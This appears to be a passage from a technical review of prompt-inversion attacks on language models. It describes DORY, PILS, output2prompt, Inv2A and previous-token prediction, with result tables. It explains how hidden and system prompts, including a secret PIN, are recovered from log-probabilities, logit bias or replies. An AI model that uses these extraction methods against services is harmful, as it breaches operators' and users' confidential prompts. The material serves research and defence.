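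The newest models often return fewer log-probabilities or none. Gemini 3 returns none, and OpenAI's rules vary by model. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's older chat interface, states that support for parameters can differ, "particularly for newer reasoning models", which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI lists log-probabilities among the extra data developers can request with a reply from its newer Responses interface.

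In a 2025 forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that requesting log probabilities for the top 20 tokens worked with GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI scheduled that model to shut down on October 23, 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are also not reasoning models, were still on OpenAI's list that month with no shutdown date.

Access to log-probabilities is more restricted for reasoning models. In August 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for them. OpenAI's page for one of its 2026 flagship models, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning effort settings from low to max, with no option to turn reasoning off. Some GPT-5 models return log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. If GPT-6 Astra has the same restriction, it never returns them.

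*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) notes that users can recover the differences between logits anyway if a service still allows logit bias.

Even a service that returns 20 values shows only a tiny part of the distribution. Nazir and colleagues estimate that determining GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state takes about 4,600 values, out of a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so 20 values are about 0.4% of the number needed.

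### A few probabilities at every step

A service that returns the top 20 log-probabilities does so for every token of its reply, so a customer can collect thousands of them from a single answer. No published inverter appears to use top-*k* log-probabilities from many steps. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey whose current version also covers work from 2025, describes methods that recover prompts from one full distribution, from generated text, or from sequences of compressed distributions, but none that does this.

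The closest method is *DORY* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which uses the generated text and the probability that the target model gave to each chosen token. The model generated its replies greedily, so the chosen token was always the most likely one. In effect, DORY receives the top-*k* log-probabilities with *k* = 1 over the whole reply.

DORY involves no training. It relies on a model's tendency to be more confident when it repeats words from its prompt, which Gao and colleagues found in the replies of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 Chat and ChatGLM2. They measured the model's uncertainty about each token as the negative logarithm of the token's probability, which in the France example is 0.187 for "Paris" and 6.187 for "banana". Tokens that also appeared in the prompt had 40% to 61% lower uncertainty than tokens that didn't.

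DORY uses this pattern to pick out likely prompt words:

1. It shows a language model several replies with their true prompts, then the reply to the hidden prompt, and asks for a draft of that prompt.
2. It extracts a key sentence from the reply and keeps the tokens whose uncertainty is below the average for the reply. These tokens are the hint.
3. It runs the draft through the target model and extracts a hint from the new reply in the same way. Tokens that appear only in this second hint are noise, meaning words that probably don't belong in the prompt.
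4. It gives the language model the reply, the draft, the hint and the noise, and asks for a better prompt.

An example from DORY's instructions starts with the draft "Provide a Python function to find the biggest number in a list." The hint contains "function", "largest" and "number", and the noise is "biggest". The improved prompt is "Write a function that finds the largest number in a list."

Gao and colleagues ran the method on GPT-3.5 with and without the hint and noise to measure what the probabilities add. The table shows two of their measures. BLEU-1 is a version of BLEU that compares only single words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

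| Clues | Alpaca, BLEU-1 | Alpaca, ROUGE-L | Arxiv Math, BLEU-1 | Arxiv Math, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 28.4 | 48.1 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Text and hint | 40.9 | 48.5 | 45.2 | 59.8 |
| Text, hint and noise | 43.2 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 60.0 |

On general instructions from Alpaca, the hints raised BLEU-1 by 15 points but didn't improve ROUGE-L. BLEU penalizes both extra words and guesses that are too short, so the hints may have helped mainly by leading the model to write guesses of the right length. On Arxiv Math, a set of mathematical questions, both scores rose, which is better evidence that the hints supplied missing content.

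The gains may also depend less on the probabilities than they seem to. Gao and colleagues tried replacing the average with a fixed limit on uncertainty, which they varied from 0.05 to 0.5 (minimum probabilities of 95% and 61%). On Alpaca, BLEU-1 stayed between 40.4 and 40.7 across that range, so exactly which tokens passed the test made little difference. A short list of key words may help the language model however the words are chosen. Gao and colleagues didn't test a list chosen without probabilities, which would have settled the question.

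Gao and colleagues also compared DORY with an inverter that, like L2T, read one full distribution. On Alpaca prompts to Llama 2 Chat, DORY had a BLEU-1 of 42.8, while the inverter had 18.3 after training on 5,000 examples and needed at least 40,000 to catch up. With little training data, the words of a reply and one probability for each were more useful than 32,000 probabilities from a single step.

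The order reverses with plenty of training data. Nazir and colleagues compared DORY's published scores with those of PILS, which uses compressed distributions from 16 steps. On Alpaca prompts, PILS scored 80.5 BLEU and DORY 22.6. But PILS was trained on about two million prompts, including others from Alpaca, while DORY used only a handful of examples, so the difference reflects both fuller distributions and far more training.

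To measure what the tail adds over many steps, researchers would need to train two inverters on the same prompts, one with the top 20 log-probabilities from each step and one with the full distributions. The outcome is hard to predict from the single-step results. A reply of 230 tokens comes with 4,600 top-20 values, as many as Nazir and colleagues need to determine one hidden state of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those values come from 230 different hidden states, each depending on the reply so far as well as the prompt.

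## Do distributions from later generation steps reveal more?

L2T uses only the distribution for the first token of the reply. Nazir and colleagues designed PILS to use a distribution from every step, because a model may not use some parts of its prompt until later in its reply. PILS exactly rebuilt 24.3% of familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat with one step and 51.1% with 64 steps. Part of that gain may come from the words of the reply, which a sequence of distributions also reveals.

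### Why the first step may leave things out

Suppose a prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe followed by a limerick about the cook. The reply will probably begin with "Sure" or "Here", and the request for a limerick has little effect on which word comes first. The request starts to matter a few hundred tokens later, when the recipe ends.

The hidden state behind the first distribution has plenty of room for both requests. Specifying a prompt of 64 tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary takes at most about 960 bits (64 × log₂ 32,000). The hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision.

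Llama 2 has little need to use that room, though, because it is a transformer, a type of network that keeps internal states for every earlier token and uses them at each new step. Information about the request for a limerick therefore remains available at later steps. The last layer's hidden state is used only to produce the logits for the next token. Any information stored for later steps has to be in earlier layers, and it may not affect the first distribution at all.

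Earlier research found that a model's internal state at one position partly predicts tokens several positions ahead. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) considers two explanations: "pre-caching", in which the model computes information now for use in later predictions, and "breadcrumbs", in which the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. The experiments found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

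*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a further test on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from a single internal state. The maps relied more on features that directly help predict the next token than on pre-cached features, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

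If that holds for other models, the first distribution should reflect the parts of a prompt that affect the first word, and only faintly reflect the parts that affect later words. Neither paper tests prompt recovery, so this is indirect evidence about inversion.

### Compressing a distribution without loss

Sixteen full distributions from Llama 2 contain 512,000 log-probabilities per prompt, which is too many to feed to an inverter the size of T5-base. PILS reduces each distribution to about 4,200 numbers, which loses no information in exact arithmetic.

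The method relies on the constant difference between logits and log-probabilities. Write *h* for the hidden state and *w*ᵢ for the matrix row of token *i*. The token's logit is the product *w*ᵢ · *h*, and its log-probability is

log *p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *h* − log *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *e* raised to each logit. *Z* is the same for every token, so it disappears when we subtract one log-probability from another:

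log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*.

The right-hand side is linear in *h*, so each difference between two log-probabilities gives one linear equation in the hidden state. Enough of these equations determine *h*.

Take a model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, (2, 1):

| Token | Matrix row | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Log-ratio to "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
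| red | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.237 | −1.440 | 2 |
| blue | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.087 | −2.440 | 1 |
| green | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.644 | −0.440 | 3 |
| grey | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.032 | −3.440 | 0 |

The last column is each token's log-probability minus that of "grey". The values for "red" and "blue" are 2 and 1, which together are the hidden state. The value for "green" is always the sum of those two, so it adds no information. Although "green" is by far the most likely token, an observer can work out its probability from those of the other three.

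The hidden state appears directly in this table only because the rows are simple. If the observer kept "red" and "green" instead, the log-ratios would be 2 and 3, a mixture of the hidden state's two numbers. Nazir and colleagues prove in general that the log-ratios of any chosen set of tokens are a linear transformation of the hidden state. The same matrix applies to every prompt, so the inverter can learn from examples to interpret the log-ratios without knowing the matrix.

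The hidden state, a vector of *D* values, is recoverable only if *D* of the differences between the chosen tokens' rows and the reference row are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

If the condition is only narrowly met, small rounding errors can cause large errors in the recovered numbers. Suppose the vocabulary also had a token "crimson" with the row (1, 0.01). Its log-ratio to "grey" would be 2.01. An observer who kept only "red" and "crimson" could correctly recover the second number as (2.01 − 2) / 0.01 = 1. But a rounding error of 0.005 in the log-ratio for "crimson" would change that result by 0.5.

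Nazir and colleagues initially used the first *D* tokens in the vocabulary list. The inverter did better with a random set of *D* + 100 tokens, probably because some of the first *D* have almost dependent rows. A random set is less likely to contain many near-duplicates, and the 100 extra tokens provide spare equations. In their summary, they say that almost any set of *D* tokens would work in practice.

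The underlying property, called the softmax bottleneck, was already known. A model's outputs vary in only as many independent directions as its hidden state has numbers. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used this limit to study models they could reach only through a commercial interface. From the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that its hidden state has about 4,096 numbers.

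The compression also makes an attack cheaper. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the target, collecting 21 steps for PILS would cost less than collecting the single full distribution that L2T needs. Storage is still a constraint, because the training data for two million prompts with 16 steps each took up more than 500 gigabytes.

A small network reduces the roughly 4,200 numbers from each generation step to a vector of 768, which may lose information. T5's encoder then processes the vectors from 16 steps as it would a text of 16 tokens.

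### What more steps add

The table shows results for Llama 2 Chat. The exact match rates for familiar prompts have standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Steps in training | Steps in testing | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match | Exact match, Alpaca Code | Exact match, Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55.3 | 72.9 | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 16 | 71.8 | 84.2 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
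| 16 | 32 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| 32 | 32 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| 32 | 64 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

Using distributions from 64 generation steps instead of one doubles the rate of exact recovery on familiar prompts. On the programming requests in Alpaca Code, it raises the rate from 3.2% to 60.5%, which is higher than the rate on familiar prompts.

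On Alpaca Code, the one-step inverter rebuilt only 3.2% of the prompts, while an inverter given more of the target model's output rebuilt 60.5%. The prompts were equally unfamiliar to both inverters, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the one-step inverter's low score. The first distribution must have lacked the missing details or held them in a form that the one-step inverter couldn't use.

Results on Anthropic HH improved much less. With 64 steps, PILS rebuilt only 13.0% of these prompts exactly, although its token F1 rose from 39.6 with one step to 65.7. Some of the guesses that fail exact match are still close in meaning. When the prompt asked for the best way to kill a human being, Llama 2 Chat refused to give information on "harming or killing humans", and PILS guessed a question about the most effective way to kill a human.

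Results also depend on the target model and the kind of prompt. With 16 steps, PILS rebuilt 30.2% of familiar prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It did much worse on system prompts than on users' prompts.

### Words the reply repeats, and words it doesn't

Nazir and colleagues tested when each part of a prompt becomes recoverable by giving a PILS inverter the first step of a reply, then the first two, and so on. Their heatmaps have a row for each added step and a column for each token of the true prompt. The shade of each cell shows how much probability the inverter gave to that token.

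One heatmap covers the earlier example, "Tell me about a time when you felt afraid." The inverter's guess changed as follows:

| Steps seen | Reply so far | How the guess ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | "a time, you was to" |
| 4 | I'm just | "when you were scared of" |
| 13 | … I don't have | "when you were very." |
| 14 | … personal | "when you felt scared." |
| 22 | … including fear. | "when you felt afraid." |

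The opening, "Tell me about a time", was correct from the first step. "Afraid" appeared in the guess one step after the reply used the related word "fear". "Felt" appeared one step after the reply used "have", which has an unrelated meaning. Perhaps "have" led the model to predict something about having feelings or experiences, which pointed to "felt".

At step 4, the reply so far was only "I'm just", which doesn't mention any emotion, but the inverter had already guessed "scared". Unless this was luck, the first four distributions contained information about fear 17 steps before the reply mentioned it. The inverter then guessed "very" instead of "scared" for several steps. It was trained on 16-step inputs, so its guesses from shorter inputs may be less reliable.

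In another example, Llama 2 Chat was asked to reverse the string "Make your bed and come downstairs for breakfast" and began by quoting it word for word. The inverter recovered the complete prompt after 18 steps, as the quotation ended.

Nazir and colleagues argue that this tendency to echo the prompt explains much of the benefit of later steps. Chat models usually paraphrase their prompts, while base models, which have no chat training, often repeat them verbatim. In many of the successful recoveries, the reply echoes the prompt. When a user asked "How many US presidents have been women?", the reply began by stating that "zero US presidents have been women", and PILS recovered the question exactly.

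Echoing may also explain the large gain on Alpaca Code. One prompt asked Llama 2 Chat to change a loop so that it counts down from 10 to 1. The first 16 tokens of the reply went no further than "Sure! Here's the modified loop that prints the numbers from 10 to". The reply later repeats the prompt's phrase "in descending order" and then gives the new code, but an inverter that stops at step 16 misses both.

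Details that the reply doesn't repeat are easier to lose. Another prompt was "Edit this code snippet in Python to remove any errors and improve readability." The user hadn't included any code, so the model's reply was a request for the snippet and an offer to look for errors and make it more readable. PILS reconstructed the prompt as "Edit this code snippet in a way that it will improve its readability." This leaves out Python, which the reply hadn't mentioned, but it also leaves out the errors, which the reply had mentioned, so PILS can miss a detail even when the reply repeats it.

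A detail in the prompt can also affect later generation steps unrelated to it. Bhardwaj and Kaya (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model to keep it secret, and asked for lists of random integers. For each possible PIN, they then calculated how likely the model was to write the same lists with that PIN in its prompt. This calculation requires the model's weights.

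A single list could be used to tell which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none, with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% when the lists excluded numbers that matched a PIN, rearranged its digits or differed from it by one digit. Combining about 20 filtered lists was enough to identify 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities.

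Bhardwaj and Kaya also trained linear probes on Qwen's hidden states and could read the PIN's digits throughout generation. A linear probe that works on the last layer's hidden state would work just as well on PILS's input, because one is a linear transformation of the other. This isn't guaranteed for probes on earlier layers.

### Testing with more steps than in training

An inverter trained on 16 generation steps recovers prompts more accurately when given 32. Exact match rose by 5 points on familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat and by 33 on Alpaca Code. The paper's abstract gives the range of improvement as 5 to 27 points, which excludes the 33-point gain in its results.

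Extra steps at test time helped almost as much as extra steps in training. With 32 test steps, the inverter trained on 16 steps rebuilt 45.4% of familiar prompts, compared with 47.0% for the one trained on 32, a difference of about one standard error. This matters because collecting and storing long outputs for two million training prompts takes a lot of compute and storage, while an attacker needs only one long output for each target prompt.

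Nazir and colleagues trained inverters on 1, 8, 16 and 32 generation steps and tested them on outputs from up to 128 steps. Scores kept rising as the number of test steps passed the number used in training, then levelled off. Inverters trained on more steps stayed ahead. With 32 test steps, for example, the one trained on 16 beat the one trained on 8.

The inverter trained on one step didn't benefit from extra steps. Presumably it never learned to combine information from several vectors, since each of its training inputs had only one.

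The others may owe their flexibility to T5. Google had trained it on much longer texts, so it could already process long inputs. T5 also represents position by the distance between tokens rather than by their place in the sequence, so it has no separate weights for the twentieth position that would go untrained when the training inputs cover only 16 steps.

### Later probabilities or later words?

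PILS uses greedy decoding, so the most likely token at each step is the next token of the reply. Someone with the full distributions can read off the whole text. PILS keeps only the probabilities of a random selection of tokens, which may not include the most likely one. But these probabilities determine the hidden state, which determines all the others, so a well-trained inverter could learn to recover the text from them.

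The improvement from 24.3% to 51.1% may therefore come both from the probabilities at later steps and from the reply itself, which gives the inverter up to 64 words that often repeat the question. Nazir and colleagues didn't train a version of PILS on the same greedy replies without the probabilities, so their results don't show how much each source contributes. They do compare PILS with output2prompt, but that inverter normally uses dozens of sampled replies instead of one greedy reply.

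Researchers could instead feed the target model the same fixed reply after every prompt and record its next-token distribution at each step. The words of the reply would then carry no information about the prompt, so any benefit from later steps would have to come from the probabilities.

The closest published test uses SODA, a search algorithm by Skapars and colleagues. They varied the number of output tokens it received and the number of log-probabilities per token. In the text-only runs, SODA searched for a prompt from which greedy decoding would produce the observed reply. The prompts were one to three random tokens long, the target model was TinyStories-33M, and each search ran for at most 1,000 steps. The table shows the share of prompts that SODA recovered exactly.

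| What SODA received for each output token | 1 output token | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Top 1 log-probability | 1.6% | 26.1% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 25 | 54.7% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 91.6% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| Full distribution | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

At 100 output tokens, adding a single log-probability per token raised exact recovery from 16.7% to 69.0%, so later probabilities can add a great deal to what the text reveals. The table also shows that a few log-probabilities from each of many steps can make up for the missing tail of the distribution. The top 25 from ten steps gave a rate of 94.9%, compared with 54.7% for the top 25 from one step.

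When SODA received full distributions, those from later steps didn't help. It rebuilt 99.9% of the strings from one step's distribution, and the rate fell slightly as it received distributions from more steps. The extra distributions can't have removed information, so they probably made the search harder to complete in 1,000 iterations.

PILS, by contrast, gains a lot from later steps even though it starts with the equivalent of a full distribution. One explanation is that PILS's prompts are much longer than three tokens, and the first distribution doesn't contain all their details. Another is that the details are there but PILS can't extract them until they appear more clearly in a later step, for example as the most likely next word. Both may be true, and SODA's results on such short strings can't show which matters more.

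For these very short prompts, 50 tokens of greedy text seem to be enough to identify the prompt, even though SODA usually failed to find it from text alone. Skapars and colleagues counted how often SODA found a wrong string that fit the output. With one token of text, 98.2% of the strings that fit were wrong. With ten tokens, 48.8% were wrong, and with 50, none were, though SODA found the right string only about one time in six. The log-probabilities therefore seem mainly to make the prompt easier to find.

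Tests on other target models offer a further clue about what PILS uses. Nazir and colleagues took the 16-step inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and applied it to two other models without retraining. Their hidden states don't match Llama 2's, so they needed a conversion:

1. Keep the log-probabilities of the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies. Llama 2 and Mistral, for example, share 24,184.
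2. Find the Llama 2 hidden state that would come closest to producing those values.
3. Compute the distribution that Llama 2 would produce from that hidden state, and compress it as usual.

Token F1 on familiar prompts fell from 84.2 to 47.4 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and to 37.7 for Mistral 7B Instruct. With 16 steps, the Llama 2 result was barely better than the 43.6 that L2T had scored on the same model with one step. On Anthropic HH, 16 steps did worse than one, scoring 23.8 compared with 32.5.

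PILS's poor transfer to a new target suggests that it does not mainly reconstruct the words of the reply, since two chat models often answer a question in similar words. Output2prompt, which uses only text, scored 61.0 on Mistral. Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS learns to use features specific to its target, while an inverter that gets only text has to learn more general ones. But the conversion is only approximate, and it could have distorted the words as well as the finer details of the probabilities.

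## How much of a prompt can be rebuilt from generated text alone?

Most people who use a language model see only the text it generates. The first inverter of this kind got many of a prompt's tokens right from a single reply but never rebuilt a whole prompt. Output2prompt uses 64 sampled replies to the same prompt and exactly rebuilds about a fifth of prompts like those it was trained on. A 2025 method rebuilds about a tenth from one reply.

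### One reply, or thousands of first tokens

The simplest approach is to train a model to write out the prompt from a reply. Morris and colleagues did this in 2023 with T5-base, using replies sampled from Llama 2 Chat. T5-base's guesses scored 25.6 BLEU and 65.1 token F1, and none matched the prompt exactly. If the researchers tested about 250 prompts, as they seem to have done for L2T, the true rate of exact matches could still be around 1%.

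The gap between the two scores suggests that the inverter recovered many of the prompt's words but not its original phrasing. Morris and colleagues give the example of the reply "Bogota". A reader can guess that the prompt asked for the capital of Colombia, but not whether it was "What is the capital of Colombia?" or "Name Colombia's capital."

Counting the first tokens of many replies also gives an estimate of the next-token distribution, but Morris and colleagues found this inefficient because very unlikely tokens almost never appear. In their small-scale tests, the 1,000 most likely tokens held 98% of the probability. In a vocabulary of 32,000, the other 31,000 tokens would share the remaining 2%, an average of about one in 1.5 million each.

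To estimate a token's probability to within about 10% when it is about 1 in 1.5 million, an observer has to see the token about 100 times, which takes about 150 million samples. Measuring the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens to 16 bits with a logit bias takes 512,000 queries.

Counting takes many samples even for likely tokens. In the France example, the KL divergence between the distributions for the capital prompt and the largest-city prompt is only 0.00113. Each sample raises the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true prompt by that amount on average. If both prompts are equally likely at first, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln(100) / 0.00113, or about 4,000 samples.

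Whole replies are usually a more efficient source for rebuilding a prompt than first tokens, because two prompts that both lead to "Paris" may lead to different sentences after it.

### Sixty-four replies to one prompt

Zhang and colleagues built output2prompt to combine many whole replies. For a user's prompt to Llama 2 Chat, it works as follows:

1. Run the hidden prompt 64 times at a temperature of 1.5, and keep up to 64 tokens of each reply.
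2. Pass each reply separately through T5's encoder, which converts it into a sequence of vectors.
3. Join the 64 sequences end to end.
4. Let the decoder write the prompt one token at a time, with access to all the vectors at every step.

Encoding each reply separately saves memory because an encoder normally compares every token in its input with every other token. Encoding 64 replies of 64 tokens each as a single 4,096-token input takes about 16.8 million comparisons, while encoding them separately takes about 262,000 (64 × 64²). Zhang and colleagues trained the inverter in four hours on one graphics processor, making three passes through 30,000 prompts.

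| Inverter (target: Llama 2 Chat) | Replies per prompt | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-text inverter | 1 | 25.6 | 65.1 | 0% |
| output2prompt | 64 | 56.8 | 79.5 | 21.1% |
| output2prompt, replies encoded together | 64 | 60.6 | 81.3 | 25.0% |

Zhang and colleagues call the advantage of encoding the replies together slight. But chance would not easily explain an advantage of this size, so comparing the replies with one another probably helps the encoder somewhat.

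A language model given two solved examples and no further training did much worse than output2prompt. Its guesses had a BLEU score of 25.9, and 4% of them matched the prompt exactly.

Increasing the number of replies from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7, and cosine similarity fell slightly. Either 64 replies already contained most of what the inverter could use, or an inverter trained on 64 replies had not learned to use more. Zhang and colleagues didn't train one on 256, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

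The inverter also worked on replies from models it hadn't trained on, though less well. For GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2B, the inverter rebuilt 6% to 9% of prompts exactly, with BLEU scores between 31 and 33.

### Why varied replies help

When Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.5 to 1.0, output2prompt's BLEU fell from 56.9 to 45.0. Lower temperatures make replies more alike, so each additional reply adds less information about the prompt.

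In the France example, the chance that "London" appears at least once in 64 samples of the next token is 62% at a temperature of 1.0 and 95% at 1.5. For "banana", it rises from 12% to 55%. A higher temperature therefore reveals more of the alternative tokens, which depend on the prompt. If Zhang and colleagues used the same inverter at both temperatures, though, some of the drop may have come from testing it on replies unlike those in its training data.

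Using several replies also helps to distinguish the prompt's content from details added in a single reply. In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) used GPT-3.5 to infer a prompt from replies about start-up ideas. From one reply, GPT-3.5 produced a guess that included "customer service", "data analytics" and "cybersecurity", which were in the reply but not in the prompt. From five replies, it produced a guess that left these out and recovered more of the prompt's details, including "two", "AI" and "missions".

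This explanation implies that a high temperature shouldn't help an inverter that sees only one reply, since it has no other replies to compare it with. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tested output2prompt on single replies. BLEU was 29.6 at a temperature of 0.5, 29.1 at 1.0 and 24.5 at 2.0.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Output2prompt did much worse on two other collections, ShareGPT and Unnatural Instructions, and almost none of its guesses on either were exact. ShareGPT contains prompts that people sent to ChatGPT and later shared. Unnatural Instructions contains instructions that an OpenAI model wrote from a few examples.

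The table's last column shows how often GPT-4o answered yes when Zhang and colleagues asked it whether the true and rebuilt prompts were likely to produce similar outputs.

| Test prompts | BLEU | Token F1 | Judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 56.9 | 79.5 | 82.9% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 4.4 | 36.0 | 63.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions, after fine-tuning | 29.5 | 65.8 | 81.0% |
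| ShareGPT | 2.5 | 29.5 | 43.8% |
| ShareGPT, after fine-tuning | 7.5 | 42.9 | 39.5% |

Both collections contributed to Instructions-2M, but most of that set comes from LaMini, so a sample of 30,000 prompts probably included few from either.

Much of the fall on Unnatural Instructions came from limits in what the inverter had learned, not from a lack of information in the replies. Fine-tuning the inverter on no more than 100 examples raised BLEU from 4.4 to 29.5 without adding any information to the replies. The inverter may have learned how such prompts are usually worded.

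Fine-tuning helped much less on ShareGPT. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues had set the inverter's maximum length to 64 tokens, so it couldn't rebuild longer prompts in full. GPT-4o's ratings for ShareGPT fell slightly even though word overlap rose. Zhang and colleagues caution that these ratings are noisy, since GPT-4o often treats very similar prompts as different.

### Newer methods that need fewer replies

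Returning only text and setting the temperature to 0 isn't a foolproof way to protect a prompt, because newer inverters can rebuild some prompts from a single reply. Morris and colleagues had called it the only foolproof way. It would still remove the benefit output2prompt gets from having many replies, since all 64 replies to the same prompt would be identical.

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* introduces **Inv2A**, which uses the target model itself to guess the prompt. A T5 encoder processes the reply, and a small extra layer converts the encoder's output into vectors like those the target normally receives for input tokens, from which the target generates the guess. Only the encoder and the extra layer are trained, but the attacker needs a copy of the target's weights.

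In the first stage of training, the encoder learns to give similar vectors to replies to the same prompt and dissimilar vectors to replies to different prompts. In the second stage, the encoder and the extra layer learn from pairs of replies and prompts. The researchers trained Inv2A on the same eight collections they had used to retrain L2T, with replies of up to 256 tokens from Llama 2 Chat. They tested every method in the table on one reply per prompt.

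| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inv2A | 41.8 | 65.9 | 10.4% |
| output2prompt | 35.3 | 60.2 | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o with four solved examples | 26.8 | 51.7 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with four solved examples | 15.5 | 38.0 | 0.8% |

These results show that one reply is sometimes enough to recover a prompt exactly, although Morris and colleagues' single-text inverter never recovered one exactly. The test prompts differ, and replies of up to 256 tokens give an inverter more information than short ones.

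The researchers attribute Inv2A's advantage to the target model, which they argue already contains an implicit mapping from replies to prompts. Their tests support this only modestly. When they replaced Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen2 as the model that guesses the prompt, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4 and exact match from 6.7% to 6.6%, so most of the benefit seems to come from using any capable language model. Without the encoder, Llama 2 scored 1.3 BLEU when given four solved examples and 26.5 after fine-tuning.

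General knowledge of language matters even more for unfamiliar prompts. On Anthropic HH prompts to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Inv2A scored 30.4 BLEU and output2prompt scored 12.4. GPT-4o, which was given solved examples but not trained on the task, scored 29.6.

In *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a T5 model to rebuild a prompt from a single GPT-4 reply. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding guesses with a BLEU score above 50 and penalizing the rest. This raised BLEU from 58.7 to 62.7 on factual questions, but only from 58.9 to 59.3 on general instructions. These scores may not be comparable with those in other papers, because they are high for every method. Even GPT-3.5, with no training for the task, scored 33.3 on the general instructions.

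**Previous-token prediction.** *PTP* trains a language model to write backwards. It first has Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, generate a text of up to 256 tokens starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. It then reverses the order of the tokens in each text and trains a new model of the same design, from scratch, on the reversed texts. Finally, it fine-tunes the new model on 400 ShareGPT prompts, each joined to Qwen's reply and reversed in the same way.

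The new model receives a reply in reverse order and continues it, and the continuation is then reversed to give a guess at the prompt. The method works from a single reply and doesn't need the target model's weights or probabilities.

The researchers tested the method on 100 other ShareGPT prompts and compared it with versions of output2prompt that they trained themselves, and with Li and Klabjan's method:

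| Method (target: Qwen3-0.6B) | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token prediction | 63.1 | 67.0 | 86.1 |
| output2prompt, 30,000 general and 400 ShareGPT prompts | 40.6 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| output2prompt, 400 ShareGPT prompts only | 33.5 | 64.9 | 87.0 |
| Reverse prompt engineering | 2.4 | 11.9 | 65.3 |

Previous-token prediction scores far higher on BLEU but slightly lower than the best version of output2prompt on the other two measures. A large group of its guesses are almost perfect and a smaller group are much worse, which may explain the difference. BLEU rewards word-for-word matches, while output2prompt seems to produce more paraphrases.

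The researchers also report an "exact" score of 64.8, but this can't be the percentage of prompts rebuilt word for word. Each perfect guess has a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 would then be at least 64.8, and they report 63.6. Their F1 scores are also hard to interpret. They report an F1 of 21.0 for output2prompt, although its ROUGE-L of 69.9 implies that most of the words match. The exact score and F1 may both count only tokens in the same position as in the true prompt.

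The test was also easier than some earlier ones. Output2prompt scored 40.6 BLEU here, compared with 7.5 when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ShareGPT prompts to Llama 2 Chat. *PTP* used prompts of only about 25 to 30 tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Previous-token prediction scored only 17 BLEU on replies from Llama 2 Chat.

The researchers argue that the 400 prompts mainly teach the new model how to format its predictions. But when they fine-tuned it on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M instead, BLEU on the ShareGPT prompts fell to 25.8. Like the other inverters, this one depends heavily on having training prompts similar to the test prompts.

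**Reverse prompt engineering**, Li and Klabjan's method, rebuilds a prompt from five replies to it, without any training. GPT-3.5 proposes five candidate prompts, and the method runs each one to get a new reply. It measures the word overlap between each new reply and each of the five originals, then scores the candidate by averaging the mean and highest overlap. GPT-3.5 then describes how the new replies differ from the originals and revises the candidates. After five rounds and 230 queries in total, the method returns the highest-scoring candidate.

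Li and Klabjan report only cosine similarity, which was 6% higher than output2prompt's on replies from Llama 2 Chat. This measure depends heavily on the embedding model. On one test set, the same guesses scored 90.1% with one OpenAI model and 71.2% with another. The BLEU of 2.4 in the *PTP* comparison suggests that the method can rebuild very little of a prompt's wording, at least for a small target model.

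### When several prompts fit the same text

Different prompts can produce the same reply. Ye and colleagues point out that "50" could answer a question about the number of US states or a request to subtract 50 from 100. An inverter given only that reply cannot determine which of the two prompts was used.

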